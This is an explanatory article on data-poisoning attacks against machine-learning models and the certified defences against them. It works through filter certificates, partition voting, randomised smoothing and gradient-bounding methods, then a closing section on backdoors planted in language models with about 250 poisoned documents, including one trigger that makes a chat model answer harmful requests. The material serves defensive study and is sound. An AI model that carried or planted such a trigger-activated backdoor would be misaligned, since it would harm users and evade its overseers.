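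In regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, an attacker may not even need to know the filter. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks designed against an undefended model, which balance damage against a general measure of how detectable each point is. The attacks bypassed existing defences, and some defences performed worse than no defence at all. Each point does less harm, so the attacker may need more of them. The researchers consider it realistic to control enough points when the data comes from many sensors of the same make, since one security flaw can expose them all.

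BayesClean is a filter that uses Bayesian linear regression, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects points according to where they fall within that uncertainty. Unlike many defences, it can be used without knowing the poison fraction. It improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and used a substantial amount of poison. But the attacker in this setting does not know which defence is in use, so the result does not show how BayesClean would perform against an attack designed to defeat it.

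### Where the certificates still hold

Discarding outliers therefore does not always protect against poisoning, even when the attacker adds only 3% poisoned data. But the attacks do not contradict the 2017 certificate for handwritten 1s and 7s at poison fractions up to 5%. When Koh and colleagues ran the influence attack on that dataset, MNIST-1-7, with 3% poison, the test error hardly changed. This was despite their filters removing much less data than the certified one, which gave the attacker more freedom than the certificate allows.

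The protection depends on the slab as well as the sphere. Without the slab, the influence attack raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 0.7% to 4% with only 1% poison. On Dogfish, even with the slab, the attack raised the error to 5% with 1% poison and to 8% with 3% poison. Here too, the results may exaggerate the danger because the attacker knew the test images.

The certificate for 1s and 7s also does not apply to harder tasks with similar images. On all ten MNIST digits, the min-max attack with 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the training-loss filter and to 15.2% against the sphere filter.

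## What must be true for the bound to hold?

No attack described so far contradicts the certificate for handwritten 1s and 7s, but the certificate is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that discarding honest outliers hardly changes the model. Their calculation also needs a convex loss, a way to find the worst point in the feasible set, and clean data to start from. The certificate covers only an attacker who adds points to raise the average loss.

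### Training loss close to test loss

For the bound to hold, every model that training could produce must have an average loss on the clean points that is close to its loss on new ones. With thousands of clean points, this would almost certainly be true of a model chosen before anyone saw the data. But the attacker sees the clean data before choosing the poison, and could steer training towards a model that does well on those particular points and badly on others. Steinhardt and colleagues call this an overfitting attack.

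A theorem by Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2009) gives such a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ of length at most ρ satisfies

```
|C(θ) − L(θ)|  ≤  ρR × ( √(4/n) + √(log(1/δ) / 2n) )
```

C(θ) is the clean training loss, L(θ) is the test loss, and R is the maximum length of a clean input x. Every clean point therefore scores between −ρR and ρR. The poison fraction doesn't appear because the theorem covers every θ, however the attacker produced it.

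For MNIST-1-7, n is 13,007. With δ = 0.05 and, for example, ρR = 10:

```
√(4 / 13,007)             ≈ 0.0175
√(log 20 / 26,014)        ≈ 0.0107
10 × (0.0175 + 0.0107)    ≈ 0.28
```

The certified training loss is below 0.1, so in this case the theorem guarantees only a test loss below about 0.38. It guarantees less for the smaller datasets:

| Dataset | Clean points | Clean points per feature | Largest gap if ρR = 10 |
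|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 16.6 | 0.28 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Enron | 4,137 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

To reduce the gap to 0.03 with ρR = 10, the defender would need about 1.15 million images. With 13,007 images, ρR would have to be about 1.06. A point has zero hinge loss only if its score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, so with scores limited to about 1.06, nearly every clean point would have some loss.

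The theorem has to cover the worst distribution, so the real gap may be much smaller than the theorem allows. In practice, the certificate relies on the small gap that researchers observe. On MNIST-1-7, none of the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues ran against the oracle filter pushed the test error above 4%, which is consistent with that filter's certificate of 7%. But these runs test only the models that those attacks produced.

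Koh and colleagues conclude from indirect evidence on Enron that their attacks on the sphere filter weren't exploiting overfitting. A stronger penalty on large weights should reduce overfitting, but it generally made the attacks more harmful. They are more cautious about Dogfish, which has about as many features as images. When Suya and colleagues attacked it with no filter and with knowledge of the test images, the test error was about five times the error on the clean training data.

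A defender can check for this problem by holding back some clean data, running the strongest available attacks and comparing the two losses. A large gap is a reason to distrust the certificate. A small gap is encouraging, but another attack might widen it.

### Keeping every honest point

The derivation assumes that the defender keeps every clean point. Steinhardt and colleagues expect this assumption to matter little if the filter isn't too aggressive, but in their experiments they set the sphere and slab filters to each exclude 30% of the clean data.

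Outlier removal can discard clean points even when a linear classifier fits all of them. Suppose 90% of the clean points labelled +1 are at (1, 0) and 10% are at (−1, 3), while 90% of those labelled −1 are at (−1, 0) and 10% are at (1, −3). The weights (1, 2/3) classify every point correctly with zero loss. The positive centroid is (0.8, 0.3), and the positive points at (−1, 3) are about 3.2 away from it, so a sphere of radius 1 around the centroid excludes them. The negative points at (1, −3) are excluded for the same reason.

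The defender then trains on the majority alone and, with a slight penalty on large weights, ends up close to (1, 0). This model misclassifies every minority point, with a loss of 2 on each. The average clean loss is 0.2 and the error is 10%, although the attacker hasn't done anything yet. The bound at a poison fraction of 0.03 is at most 0.036, because it is calculated as if the minority were still in the training set.

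The defender can easily detect this failure at the design stage by training on filtered clean data and testing the model on unfiltered clean data. When Suya and colleagues applied a sphere and slab filter to MNIST 1–7, the clean error doubled to 2.4%, a small increase in absolute terms.

A defender could also compute the bound from only the clean points that pass the filter. For a fixed filter, this removes the approximation but gives no guarantee for the discarded points. If the filter discards 30% of the clean data, the model could be wrong on all of those discarded points, so the defender would have to add 30 percentage points to the certified error.

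### Filters that discard minorities

The points a filter discards are rarely a random sample. *FairOD* (2020), a paper on fairness in outlier detection, points out that detectors are designed to find rare points and that members of a minority are rare by definition. It reports that the minority's outlier scores rise as the minority gets smaller relative to the majority.

The clearest evidence from poisoning defences concerns neural networks. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies EPIc, a defence that repeatedly discards training images whose gradients are isolated from the others. One task was to classify faces from the CelebA collection as blond or not blond, and blond men were the rarest group. When a backdoor attack poisoned 1% of the training set, EPIc removed most of the poison, but it removed the images of blond men at a similar rate.

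To measure the harm, the researchers ran a second version that could not discard minority images. Its accuracy on the worst-served group was 54.8%, compared with 40.5% for the ordinary version. Overall accuracy was 93.9% and 94.0% respectively, so a defender who looked only at the average would have missed the harm. On a second dataset, pictures of land birds and water birds, the worst-served group lost 3 to 7 percentage points, but the results varied by about as much between runs.

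Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove an "impossibility result" about using loss to tell poisoned points from legitimate minority points. Their attacker flips the labels of points from the group that the model finds easiest. Under certain conditions, such a poisoned point nearly always has a higher loss than a legitimate minority point. For this to hold with 90% probability, the model's confidence must vary within each group by no more than about 12% of the difference between the two group averages.

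The result counts against methods that give high-loss points extra weight to help minorities, because they will give the poison extra weight too. It counts less against a filter that discards high-loss points, since the filter would remove the poison first if the defender knew when to stop. The case against filters therefore depends on the experiments, and EPIc works differently from the sphere and slab defences.

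*Picket* (2020), which describes a system for finding corrupted rows in tables, offers some evidence that filtering can treat majority and minority data similarly. In tests on two demographic datasets with noise in 20% of the rows, the system discarded 20% of all rows. For most attributes, it kept similar shares of the majority's and the minority's clean rows, differing by less than 0.05. However, a minority in those tests could make up nearly a fifth of the data, and the noise wasn't designed to resemble clean minority data or evade the filter.

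Defenders can check each group separately. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) found that a nearest-neighbour filter and Sever both lost accuracy or fairness under attack. Its proposed method removes suspicious points from one subgroup of one class at a time, retrains, and tests the new model on clean validation data. This requires clean data and group labels. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried to do without group labels by combining a poisoning defence with a method that boosts minority groups. Strict filtering removed too much of the minority for the boosting method to work, while lenient filtering left poison that the method then amplified.

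### Poison that gets good points removed

The attacker cannot influence which clean points a fixed filter discards, but may be able to make a data-dependent filter discard the most useful ones. Koh and colleagues leave this attack out of their analysis and say that this omission favours the defender.

If the filter discards a set percentage of each class, a small attack can barely change how many honest points it removes. About 1,241 of the Enron e-mails are spam, so a filter that discards 5% of each class removes 62 of them. If an attacker adds 124 e-mails labelled spam and all of them pass, the filter removes 68 honest ones instead. But the attacker may be able to choose which honest e-mails are removed by moving the centroid away from them. In the earlier example with one weight, pushing out all the honest points of one class took a poison fraction of 0.56. Nobody has established how much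 a small attack could achieve this way.

### Convex loss

The bound shows that at least one model has a low total loss on the poisoned training set. This protects the defender only if training finds a model whose loss is at least as low. Training will find one if the loss is convex, because every local minimum is then a global minimum.

A neural network's training loss can have many local minima. Suppose one has a loss of 0.05 and another has a loss of 0.9, and training on clean data leads to the first. A few poisoned points could change the loss surface near the starting weights so that training leads to the second, while adding only 0.03 to the loss at the first. A bound of 0.08 would be correct for the best available model, but the defender would end up with a model whose loss is about 0.9.

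Koh and colleagues warn that a single poisoned point might trap training in this way. They also note that an attack may work with one random seed and fail with another. The defender can train from several starting points and keep the model with the lowest loss, but this doesn't prove that no better model exists. They suggest a bounded loss to limit any single point's influence, but this has the same problem. Such a loss can't be convex unless it is constant, so it would give the attacker bad local minima to aim for.

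One way to keep the guarantee is to train only a linear classifier on the features of a network that the attacker can't influence, as in the Dogfish experiments. Training doesn't have to reach the minimum loss exactly. If it stops with a total loss 0.01 above the minimum, the defender can add 0.01 to the bound. For a convex loss, standard methods can calculate an upper limit on this gap.

### Finding the worst point

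Every value of U(θ) depends on the highest loss of any point in F. An error in one direction makes the bound loose, while an error in the other makes it invalid. Suppose the clean loss is 0.2, the poison fraction is 0.03 and the worst real e-mail has a loss of 10:

| How the defender finds the worst point | Loss found | Computed bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact search over whole-number word counts | 10 | 0.50 | correct value of U(θ) |
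| search that also allows fractional counts | 20 | 0.80 | valid but loose |
| search that stops too early | 6 | 0.38 | may be too low |

Steinhardt and colleagues avoided an invalid bound on text by allowing fractional counts for the upper bound and using the incomplete search only for the attack. Many integer solvers also report a limit on how much better an undiscovered solution could be, which a defender can safely use in place of the best point found. The random search for data-dependent filters provides no such limit, so its result could be too low.

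Whole-number counts also make the candidate attack harder to construct. If a count of 0.5 is rounded to 0 or 1 with equal probability, its expected square rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Summed over many words, this increase can push the rounded text outside the sphere. The 2017 attack allowed for this by using a smaller radius, which weakened the attack. Koh and colleagues instead limited the expected squared distance after rounding. A better attack makes the gap between the attack and the bound easier to interpret, but doesn't affect whether the bound holds.

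The choice of filter determines how difficult the search is. For an SVM or logistic regression, the defender only has to minimise a linear function over F, which Steinhardt and colleagues note is often possible even when F is a set of separate points. They also suggest filtering text with a language model, but to certify that defence, the defender would have to find the most harmful text that passes the filter, which could be very hard if the model is a large neural network.

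### Design time and deployment

Calculating the bound requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend doing it at the design stage. They suggest trying a defence on similar known datasets, and do not claim to guarantee the performance of a deployed model.

A good result at the design stage may not carry over to real data, which may differ from the test datasets in ways that nobody notices. The certificates at a poison fraction of 0.3 apply only to the oracle filter, which nobody can deploy.

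The owner of a deployed model can still use its training loss to limit how high its loss on the clean training points could be. Hinge loss is never negative, so the total loss on the clean points can't exceed the total loss on the whole training set. If the average training loss is 0.05, the filter has discarded nothing and the poison fraction is at most 0.03, then the average clean loss is at most 0.05 × 1.03, or about 0.052. An attack that ruins the model's performance on the clean training data must therefore raise the training loss too. But the owner can check this only after training, and a high loss can have causes other than poisoning. A low loss also doesn't show that the model performs well on discarded points or that it hasn't overfitted.

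With a small trusted dataset, the owner could measure the error directly. Koh and colleagues leave open whether such a dataset would also be enough to defeat attackers without rejecting honest points that don't resemble it.

### Attackers outside the certificate

A certificate is valid only up to the poison fraction that the defender assumed. If the true fraction is twice the assumed one and the filter is fixed, the poison term in U(θ) doubles and the clean term stays the same, so the bound at most doubles.

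Editing existing records is a different attack from adding new ones, because the replaced points no longer influence training. Suppose an attacker replaces 130 of the 13,007 images, about 1%, with other images that pass a fixed filter. The argument for added points still limits the loss on the untouched images, but the model may be wrong about all 130 originals, so the error on the original training set could exceed the certified level by about 1 percentage point. The average would change little, but the attacker could remove every example of a rare kind.

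Attackers who only add points can also concentrate the errors on a small group of inputs. Suppose a spam filter makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 test e-mails, and 3 of those mistakes are among 100 e-mails from one company. An attacker then makes the filter misclassify all 100 and changes nothing else. The total rises to 397 mistakes, so the average error goes from 3% to 3.97%, while the error on that company's e-mails goes from 3% to 100%.

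A group that makes up a share g of the data can have an error of up to M/g, where M is the bound on the average loss. With M = 0.07, the error is at most 14% for a group that makes up half the data and at most 70% for one that makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up 7% or less, the certificate doesn't rule out an error of 100%.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that such attacks work on neural networks. The attacker tries to reduce the model's accuracy on a subpopulation, defined as a set of inputs that are close together by some measure, without affecting the rest. Adding 126 points caused a 74% error on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, while accuracy on other images stayed similar to the clean model's. The attacker doesn't know the training data and uses a separate sample from the same source. Existing defences, including Sever,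 offered limited protection against these attacks.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) calls this goal more realistic than harming every prediction or only the prediction for one known input. A spammer, for instance, may want to get one kind of advertisement through and have no interest in ruining the filter for everyone else.

The certificate also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the clean data. A backdoor attacker breaks this assumption by adding a trigger to the test inputs. The model can then have a low average loss on ordinary inputs and still fail whenever the trigger is present.

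### Loose bounds and invalid bounds

A loose bound overstates the danger, but a defender can still rely on it. An invalid bound may understate the danger.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Consequence | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits the poison well | The poison keeps a high loss | The bound counts harmless loss as damage | Loose |
| F contains only possible inputs | The calculation allows fractional word counts | The bound covers attacks that nobody could carry out | Loose |
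| Training loss is close to test loss | The attacker exploits overfitting | Test loss can exceed the certified level | Invalid, unless the defender adds the theorem's gap, which may make it very loose |
| Discarding clean outliers changes little | The filter removes an honest minority, or poison pushes good points out | The model fails on data that the calculation treats as part of the training set | Invalid |
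| The loss is convex | Training ends in a bad local minimum | The defender's model is worse than the one behind the bound | Invalid |
| The solver finds the worst point in F | The search misses it | The computed number may be too low | Invalid |
| The design data represent the deployed data | The data differ, or the filter uses poisoned centroids | The certificate describes a different system | Invalid for the deployed model |
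| The attacker only adds points, up to the assumed fraction | The attacker edits or deletes records, or adds more poison | The attack is outside the certified class | Invalid for that attack |
| Only the average loss matters | The attacker targets a small group | The average stays low while the group's error can reach 100% | Valid for the average, but no protection for the group |

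## What do later certificates guarantee?

Later certificates cover several cases that the 2017 bound leaves out, including attacks on single predictions, edits to or deletions of training records, and neural networks. The 2017 bound, by Steinhardt and colleagues, limits the average loss of a model trained on filtered data. Most later certificates instead cover one prediction at a time, and many require the defender to train hundreds or thousands of models.

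### Voting over partitions

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that doesn't discard any data. It has four steps:

1. Compute a whole number from each training example with a fixed rule, known as a hash function. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide that number by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts.
3. Train a separate model on each part.
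4. For each new input, let the k models vote and output the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

An inserted example changes at most one vote because it goes into only one part. The other k − 1 models train on the same data as before, so their votes stay the same. This requires the hash to depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to parts in order of arrival, one extra example at the start would move all the later ones to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, or a model's vote could change even if its data did not. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seed.

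Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, 38 for "cat" and 12 for "dog". In the worst case, each inserted point turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 26 by two. After 12 insertions the vote is 26 to 24, and after 13 it is 25 to 25. The prediction is therefore safe against 13 insertions if "cat" wins ties, and against 12 if "dog" does. The general formula is

```
safe number of changes = (v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2, rounded down
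```

where v₁ is the winner's number of votes, v₂ is the number for a rival class, and t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the smallest result counts.

Deleting a point also changes only one part, so it counts as one change. Editing a point counts as two, because the old version is removed from one part and the new version may appear in another. The same photograph is therefore safe against six edits.

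Unlike the 2017 calculation, the theorem doesn't require clean data, because it holds for any training set. The owner of a suspicious dataset can train the 50 models on it and count the votes. If an attacker added no more than 12 of the points, training without them would have given the same prediction.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still certifiably classified correctly.

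| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |

With 3,000 models, each one trains on about 20 digits and is right only half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. Adding models also raises the limit on the certificate, which can never exceed half the number of models. On CIFAR-10, however, adding models makes each one so inaccurate that the winning class loses much of its lead, and the number of changes tolerated falls from nine to five. Nine changes are only 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the 509 tolerated on MNIST are about 0.85% of its training set.

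### Using each example more than once

Levine and Feizi's formula assumes that every poisoned point reaches a model that had voted for the winning class. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) make less pessimistic assumptions in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into k × d smaller parts and give each part to d of the k × d models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the models.

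For example, with k = 50 and d = 32 there are 1,600 models. If they vote in the same proportions as before, 1,216 vote "cat" and 384 vote "dog", a lead of 832. An inserted point reaches 32 models. If all 32 voted "cat", the point can reduce the lead by 64, the same proportion as before. But if 24 voted "cat" and eight voted "dog", only 24 votes can switch, and the lead falls by at most 48. The defender knows how the models that share each part voted, and can add up the worst cases. If "cat" wins ties, the prediction is safe against 13 to 17 insertions, depending on how evenly the "dog" votes are spread across the parts.

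On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, this raised the share of test images certified as correct despite ten changes, from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gain in any experiment was 4.8 percentage points, on traffic signs. Accuracy without poison stayed about the same, but the defender had to train 32 times as many models.

Better voting schemes may not improve much on these numbers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, but only if the conjecture is true and the models are the most data-efficient available.

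### One prediction or the average

If a bound on average error is 10%, an attacker may be able to cause about 100 mistakes on 1,000 test images, and the defender can't tell from the bound which images are at risk. Partition voting lets the defender calculate a separate certificate for each image. This also helps to protect small groups, such as the single company's e-mails in the earlier spam example, because the vote count for each e-mail would show how many changes to the training data its classification could withstand.

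Unlike the 2017 bound, certificates for single predictions also don't assume that the training loss is close to the test loss or that the new input comes from the same distribution as the clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting methods therefore also cover backdoor attacks, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data.

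A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the vote count shows only that poison won't change it. In tests, researchers count certified predictions only if they are correct, but the owner of a deployed system usually doesn't know the right answers.

Counting individually certified predictions can also exaggerate the danger to average accuracy. Wang and colleagues give an example with two correctly classified test images. The attacker has enough poison to change either prediction but not both, so neither image is certified, yet accuracy cannot fall below 50%. On CIFAR-10, with 50 models, no reuse of examples and an attacker who makes one change, they found that 67.9% of test images were individually certified as correct, while overall accuracy could not fall below 68.8%. The second figure takes much more computation, and they reported it only for this smallest attack. The difference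 may be larger with more poison.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing also limits an attacker's influence, by adding random noise to the training data and averaging the predictions of models trained on many noisy versions. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) used it against attackers who change only labels. Levine and Feizi describe the method as equivalent to flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability and taking the consensus.

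Suppose there are two classes and each label flips with probability 0.4. A training example labelled "spam" then keeps that label in 60% of the noisy datasets and becomes "honest" in 40%. If an attacker changes the original label, these shares swap, so the attacker has affected only 20% of the datasets. The share of models voting for any class can therefore change by at most 0.2, and a prediction with 75% of the vote would keep at least 55%. Raising the flip probability to 0.45 reduces the maximum shift to 0.1 but leaves the models with less information to learn from.

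Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, which let them calculate the average exactly without training thousands of models. Since the attacker could not change the inputs, the researchers could safely learn features from all the unlabelled images first. On CIFAR-10, their method certified half the test images against 175 label flips.

Levine and Feizi then used the same advantage in a version of partition voting for label flips. Each model trains on all the images but only on the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, half of the test images were certified against 392 label flips, and accuracy without poison was 89%. On MNIST 1s and 7s, a specialised version correctly classified 95.5% of the test images and certified all of these against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. The 2017 bound covers the same digits, but its attacker can also choose the contents of the poisoned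 points.

### Random subsets

In bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the data, and the models vote. Many samples contain no poison if the attacker has changed only a few points. For example, suppose an attacker replaces 60 of 60,000 points, and each model trains on 100 random draws. The chance that a sample contains none of the replaced points is

```
(1 − 60/60,000)^100 ≈ 0.905
```

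The attacker can therefore influence at most 9.5% of all possible models. If 70% of them vote for the winning class and 20% for the runner-up, the result cannot get worse than 60.5% to 29.5%.

There are 60,000^100 possible samples, so nobody can train a model on each. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) certified bagging by training a limited number of models and estimating the vote shares statistically. Wang and colleagues report that, with an error rate of 0.1%, randomised methods of this kind certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten poisoned points and less than 25% against 20. Partition voting certified more than 46% and about 34% respectively, without any statistical error. Wang and colleagues add that the risk of a wrong certificate grows as a deployed system makes more predictions.

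*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random subsets with noise. The framework sets separate limits on the number of training points the attacker changes, the distance each input moves, the changes to labels, and the change to the test input. The attacker cannot insert or delete points.

An f-divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One example is the total variation distance, which limits how far the attacker can shift the vote share of any class. Suppose each model trains on m random draws with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every feature, and the attacker can move a share q of the training inputs by a distance of up to c. If a sample contains s altered points, the noise hides part of the change, and the total variation distance is at most

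```
δ(s) = 2Φ(c√s / 2σ) − 1
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The limit over all samples is the average of δ(s), weighted by the probability of drawing s altered points:

```
largest shift = sum over s of  P(s altered points in m draws) × δ(s)
```

In the worst case, the winning class loses this much and the runner-up gains it, so the winner needs a lead of more than twice the shift. With m = 100, q = 0.01 and c = 1, the results are:

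| Defence | Largest shift | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets only | 0.63 | more than is possible |
| Subsets and noise, σ = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Subsets and noise, σ = 1 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Noise also makes the models less accurate, which reduces the lead, so more noise isn't always better. Rose and Oprea can also use other f-divergences, some of which give stronger certificates than total variation.

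They tested a backdoor attack on MNIST 1s and 7s in which the attacker could move each altered training image, and the test image, by a distance of up to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows changing one pixel from black to white or 100 pixels by 0.1 each. With 2% of the training images altered, the method certified more than 45% of the test images. An earlier method, which added noise to the whole training set without taking subsets, could not certify any test images once more than 0.5% of the training images were altered.

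The advantage over plain bagging disappears if the attacker can make larger changes. On the ten MNIST digits, it was nearly gone at a distance of 2. Noisy labels helped only on tasks with two classes. The framework also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble.

### Tracking every model that training could produce

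Voting methods assume that one poisoned point can completely control a model that trains on it. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead calculate how far poison could move the parameters of a single model during training. They fix the starting parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. Their method covers attacks that make limited changes to inputs or labels, delete points, or replace points with arbitrary new ones.

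In its fastest form, the method stores a lowest and highest possible value for each parameter. These intervals form a box that contains every model the attacker could produce. At each training step, the method calculates the range of gradients for all the models in the box, adds the most harmful changes the attacker could make to the current batch, and enlarges the box accordingly.

A replaced point could have an arbitrarily large gradient, like the extreme e-mail that ruined the spam filter in the first section. The defender therefore has to clip each point's gradient, limiting every entry to between −κ and κ. Clipping limits how much a point can influence the model, whereas a filter limits where the point can lie.

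Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0. A batch contains ten points, each with a gradient of −0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. Without poison, the first step moves θ to 0.10. If the attacker can replace one point and κ is 1, then:

```
sum of the nine remaining gradients        −4.5
gradient of the replaced point             between −1 and 1
average over the batch                     between −0.55 and −0.35
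θ after the first step                     between 0.07 and 0.11
```

At the second step, the nine clean gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on θ, which could be anywhere between 0.07 and 0.11. The interval tends to widen with each step. When training ends, the defender checks a prediction by computing the range of possible scores for each class over the whole box. If the lowest score of the predicted class is higher than the highest score of every other class, no allowed attack could have changed the prediction.

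This works for neural networks because the calculation follows the steps of the training algorithm and doesn't assume that training finds the best model. Even if an attack leads training to a bad local minimum, the resulting model is inside the box. But the box also contains many models that no attack could produce, because the method chooses the worst points separately for each parameter and each batch. With small batches or too many training steps, the box can become so large that the certificate is useless.

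Sosnin and colleagues measured this looseness on a ten-parameter model trained on 128 synthetic two-dimensional points, where the attacker could flip one label. The fast method took 2.2 seconds, and the widths of its ten intervals added up to about 340. An exact calculation over the whole training run reduced the total to about 15, but took 54 minutes. Trying every possible label flip confirmed that an attack could reach each end of these exact intervals.

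The researchers used the fast method for larger experiments. In one, they took a network that had already learned to distinguish normal from abnormal retinal scans and retrained its last layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed a new kind of abnormality. Certified accuracy stayed above its level before retraining until about 600 images per batch could have the wrong label. The certificate was much weaker when the attacker could alter images both before and after training. Even without poison, allowing a change of 0.009 to each pixel of the test image brought certified accuracy below 50%.

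On the ten MNIST digits, Sosnin and colleagues' method certified models against label-flip attacks in a few seconds, while partition voting with 3,000 models took about 20 hours. But partition voting gave stronger guarantees in every test. Sosnin and colleagues reduced each image to 32 features for this comparison because their bounds are loose on tasks with many classes.

### Solving small cases exactly

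*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes the looseness by describing the attack, every training step and the final test in one optimisation problem. Some yes-or-no variables record which points the attacker changes, and others record whether each point has any hinge loss at each step, because only points with some loss affect the weights. If the solver finishes, it finds the most harmful attack and the exact limit on the damage.

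If the solver has to stop early, it still gives lower and upper bounds on the worst damage. The best attack found so far gives the lower bound, and the upper bound covers every attack the solver hasn't ruled out. Both bounds can be on the number of mistakes on a given test set, whereas those from the 2017 algorithm are on training loss.

All the experiments used linear models and small datasets. In one, the attacker flipped labels in a classifier's training set of 100 synthetic points. Within an hour, the solver could prove which attack was worst only for five flips or fewer. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The largest dataset had 320 medical records. An attacker who changed the target values of 50 of them by up to 0.5 could keep the training loss oscillating so that the model never settled.

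These results are hard to apply to larger systems, but they show how much accuracy other methods can fail to certify. On every dataset in the paper, existing approximate methods for bounding the training process certified an accuracy of 0%. The exact certificate covers only one initialisation and one order of the data, and the attacker in these experiments edits or replaces data points but does not add extra ones.

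### Poisoning language models with 250 documents

Researchers tested the certificates above on models far smaller than a modern language model, which learns from billions of words, largely from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned data an attack on such a model needs. Its researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

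Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, following a common rule for choosing the amount of training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

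The attack was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

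The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the effect was about the same. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

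The backdoor may not be permanent. It slowly weakened when the researchers kept training the Pythia model on only clean data, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The experiments also don't show that 250 documents are enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for every kind of harmful behaviour. Producing gibberish is a simple task to learn, and documents full of random tokens may be easier to filter than fluent German or plausible answers to harmful questions.

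### What a small fraction can hide

These results illustrate a problem with stating limits as a poison fraction ε, which is that a fixed number of harmful documents becomes a smaller fraction as the dataset grows. For the largest model in the study, even 0.1% of the training data, which a developer might consider negligible, is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones. That is around 600 times the number that was enough to plant the backdoor.

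A bound on average loss would not reveal this attack either, even if researchers could compute one for a language model. The poison term in the 2017 bound is ε times the worst loss, so at ε = 0.0000016 even a worst loss of 1,000 would add only 0.0016. The bound could be correct without protecting users from inputs that contain the trigger.

Certificates that count poisoned points fit this threat better. To tolerate 250 insertions, partition voting needs at least 500 models, and 500 are enough only if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of the largest training set into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens for each model. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. The defender would also need a certificate for every token the system writes, since each token is a separate prediction.

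If the number of documents an attacker needs stays the same as datasets grow, the defender could keep 500 parts and train each model on more data. Each model would still be much weaker than one trained on everything. Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences.

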